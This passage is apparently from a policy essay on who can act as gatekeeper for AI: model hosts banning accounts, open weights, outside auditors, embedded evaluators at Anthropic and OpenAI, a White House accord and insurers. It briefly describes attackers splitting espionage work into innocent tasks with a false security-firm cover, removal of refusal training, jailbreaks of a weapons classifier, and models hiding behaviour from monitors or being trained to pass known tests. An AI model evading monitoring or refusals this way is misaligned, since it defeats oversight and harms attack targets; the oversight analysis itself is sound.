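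The developer's position is different if the model itself is dangerous. Suppose a company trains a model that learns to hide its behaviour from the staff monitoring it. No customer has done anything wrong. The developer is the primary wrongdoer, so any gatekeeper has to be somebody else, such as a cloud company, an auditor or an insurer.

### Refusing a request instead of a customer

A chip seller has to accept or refuse a whole order, but a model host can refuse one request and answer the next, so a mistaken refusal does much less harm. In the earlier worked example, a wrongly blocked customer lost $2 million, while a biologist who can't get an answer to one harmless question may lose ten minutes.

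In January 2025 Anthropic published a test of software that screens requests and replies for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick the model, 86 percent succeeded without the software and 4.4 percent with it, so the software blocked about 95 percent of the attempts that would have worked. E-Verify, by comparison, caught an estimated 46 percent of unauthorized workers. With the software, refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and the model cost about 24 percent more to run. But human attackers adapt, and in a public challenge the following month, four participants got past the software on all eight of Anthropic's test questions.

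The host also sees only what the customer types. A security consultant and a criminal hacker may ask for the same code, and the hacker can claim to be a consultant. If users reach the model through another company's application, the host may not know who they are.

### Accounts banned in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the accounts they ban, and OpenAI has disclosed others after the fact.

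| Disclosure | What the company detected | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | A criminal using its coding tool to steal data and extort the owners | After attacks on at least 17 organizations |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A group it linked to the Chinese state, using the same tool for espionage | After attacks on about 30 targets had begun, a few of them successful |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Three Chinese AI companies using Claude's answers to train their own models | After more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
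| OpenAI, February 2026 | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, planning to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | The model refused at once, but the campaign apparently went ahead |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A user in Canada writing about violence, whom it had banned in June 2025 | About eight months before the user killed eight people |

In the espionage case, the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security firm. Refusing individual requests therefore wasn't enough, and Anthropic had to recognise the pattern across many of them. It then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. A chaperone that acts partway through an attack can still protect the remaining targets, but it would be too late if a single answer were enough to do the harm.

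The Chinese AI companies averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account would not have stood out by volume. When Anthropic banned one, another could take its place. Displaced customers usually move to another supplier, but these could return to the same one under a new name. Identity checks would make each return harder. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some business customers to verify their identity before using its more advanced models, which is far less intrusive than checking everyone who uses a chatbot.

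The Takaichi case is an example of ordinary displacement. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports on the campaign, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI detected the user early and closed the account, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The user opened a second account. The deaths are a strong argument for a duty to report, but a large penalty for every missed threat could cause the over-reporting that Takáts described in banks. OpenAI would then have reason to report many of the people who write violent fiction or confide dark thoughts to a chatbot.

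These cases cannot show what share of offenders the companies catch, because the companies choose which cases to publish and nobody can count the users they missed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that figure would rise if its detection improved or if misuse became more common.

### Why published weights remove the gate

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see users' requests, ban users or withdraw the model, because other people have copies on their own machines. It also cannot rely on the refusals it trained into the model. In 2023, researchers removed most of these refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

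Companies that host open models for customers without suitable hardware still have some control, because they can screen requests much as OpenAI does. But a customer they refuse can try another host, or rent a few chips and run the model privately.

Open models also make developers that keep their weights private less effective as gatekeepers. A user banned by OpenAI loses little if an open model can do what the user wants. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average. At that gap, refusing a newly possible kind of help gives defenders about three months before a user with the right hardware can get it from an open model. That may be long enough to repair a software flaw but not to develop a vaccine.

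With open weights, outside researchers can study the model and no supplier can cut off an honest user by mistake. For a harmless model, these benefits can easily outweigh the loss of control. The developer's last chance to act as a gatekeeper is when it decides whether to publish, and it has to decide for all future users at once.

### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

When the developer is the potential wrongdoer, the most familiar candidate for gatekeeper is an outside reviewer. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) examines firms that check whether companies building or using AI comply with the law. She sorts them into established auditors and law firms, specialist start-ups, and bodies with public accreditation, such as the "notified bodies" that certify systems under the EU's AI Act.

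These reviewers resemble financial gatekeepers because they vouch for things that outsiders can't check. A loan applicant can't inspect the model that rejected the application, just as an investor can't inspect a company's books. Some laws also require a review. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools.

Langenbucher nonetheless rejects strict liability for AI reviewers. Financial auditing has settled definitions for terms such as "materiality", but researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. A reviewer could certify a hiring tool as fair under one definition and later face a court that prefers another. Insurance would be expensive because nobody could predict the outcome of lawsuits, and cautious reviewers would demand more precautions than the risks justified.

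Auditors have too little access to the products they certify. A company may hire one to test for bias and give it no access to anything else, while the public takes the certificate to mean that the whole product is safe. Strict liability would then penalise the auditor for harm it had little chance of preventing.

Liability can be unpredictable even under an ordinary negligence standard, as a scandal over breast implants shows. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had not made unannounced inspections or checked the business records that might have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, and left compensation to national law. Germany's top civil court cleared TÜV, but French courts found it negligent for the same conduct.

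The argument from limited access is the stronger of the two. Vague standards are also a problem under negligence, and lawmakers could make them clearer by specifying the tests. Neither objection applies to a reviewer that falsely claims to have run a test. Partnoy and Coffee would have limited strict liability to a percentage or a cap. That would make it easier to insure, but even a small share of the blame is misplaced if the client hid the relevant data.

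Langenbucher proposes disclosure on two levels instead of strict liability. Reviewers would publish their general methods and standards, and give each client a short certificate or score that explained what they had tested. Outsiders could then compare reviewers without seeing a client's trade secrets. She accepts that disclosure would give away methods the reviewers had paid to develop, and might lock in standards too early. Disclosure carries a further risk with AI models, because a developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it.

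Her other proposals concern independence:

- Governments would accredit reviewers under rules modeled on those for notified bodies, which may not help design the systems they assess or sell consulting that compromises their judgment.
- Client companies would create a counterpart to the audit committee, with members who understand both the technology and the law, so that a reviewer could raise concerns without going through management.

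Accreditation would help most with start-up auditors, which have little reputation to lose and may win business by being lenient. Established auditors may sell other services to the companies they review, which creates a conflict of interest.

Neither proposal gives reviewers much power to block AI systems. Under the AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems may assess their own systems, and those that want a notified body can generally choose which one. Outside certification is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when their developers can't or don't fully follow official standards. Langenbucher acknowledges that reviewers lose their leverage when companies are free not to hire them. She expects investors and customers to demand reviews anyway, but that pressure will be weak when the people at risk are neither investors nor customers.

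### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading developers have recently begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators look for different problems than Langenbucher's reviewers do, such as a model deceiving its developer, and the standards for these evaluations are even less settled.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like that of its own staff. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks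 a redaction was justified.

That right to comment has some value. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) discussed each of five redactions. Readers learned that one redacted passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and that METR still thought withholding it was reasonable.

METR can also influence what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing part of a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with what METR had reviewed, and promised to review the report again if the changes materially affected its opinions.

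Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a government that can issue orders, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in treating the arrangement as almost worthless. Ending it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection.

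Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators. Its criteria include independence, such as that an evaluator should hold no equity in Anthropic. Accenture has the conflict Langenbucher describes in established firms, because it partners with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements on tighter terms, covering four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

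Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction protects unreleased products, but it also keeps the public from learning about a dangerous model before release, when a warning would be most useful. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. This committee is close to the audit committee Langenbucher recommends, except that the public can't tell whether it acts on what it reads.

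Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

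Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The disagreement matters because even a skilled assessor can miss problems that fall outside a narrow scope. Suppose one of ten stages of training taught a model to evade monitoring, and an assessor who examined that stage would have an 80 percent chance of noticing.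 If the assessor could examine only one stage, chosen at random, the chance of finding the problem would be 8 percent.

### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on AI safety. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by that date. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

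A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. There are also no penalties for missing the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded evaluators to the accord, so the evaluators they already have may become their auditors.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the accord |
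|---|---|---|---|
| Can they block a model? | No | No | No such power announced |
| Who pays? | Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | OpenAI pays for computing, and Transluce takes no fee | Presumably the company that hires them |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, more broadly | Not specified |
| Can the company change auditor? | Yes, at some cost to its reputation | Yes, and the announced pilots last weeks or months | Nothing announced prevents it |

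None of these reviewers is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because a developer can release a model over their objections. They are closer to whistleblowers, except that the developer has given them access. Publicising their objections can change a company's behaviour, especially if it has investors or business customers to reassure, but it's a weak check on a developer that believes a rival is about to release something better.

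Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator of frontier models still has another because it depends on access that only a few companies can give. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI both shut out would lose much of its purpose.

A law could turn these reviewers into gatekeepers by forbidding a developer to release a model, or use it internally for sensitive work, without a reviewer's approval. It would also have to prevent the developer from choosing a lenient reviewer, perhaps by letting a regulator assign one and approve any dismissal. Requiring approval would cause delay, and a reviewer afraid of blame might refuse it too often. Because the tests are unsettled, a more modest first step would be to guarantee access and publication by law and let a government agency make the final decision.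 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules.

### Insurers

Insurers could also act as gatekeepers by refusing to cover developers that skip precautions. Langenbucher notes that they may insist on outside reviewers to reduce their exposure. The best argument for relying on insurers is that they lose money when they misjudge a risk, while an auditor paid by its client may not. American fire insurers set a precedent by helping to fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety.

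Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance is a more discouraging precedent. Insurers had hoped to improve their clients' security but lacked good data on which precautions worked, and the threats kept changing. AI insurers would have even less experience to draw on. Insurers can also protect themselves without making anyone safer, by raising prices or excluding the worst risks.

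Policy limits add to the problem. Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover, and a $20 million safety programme would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The programme would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer has little financial reason to require it. Insurers are better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as fraud or faulty software, but a developer has little reason to insure against those losses unless it is liable for them.
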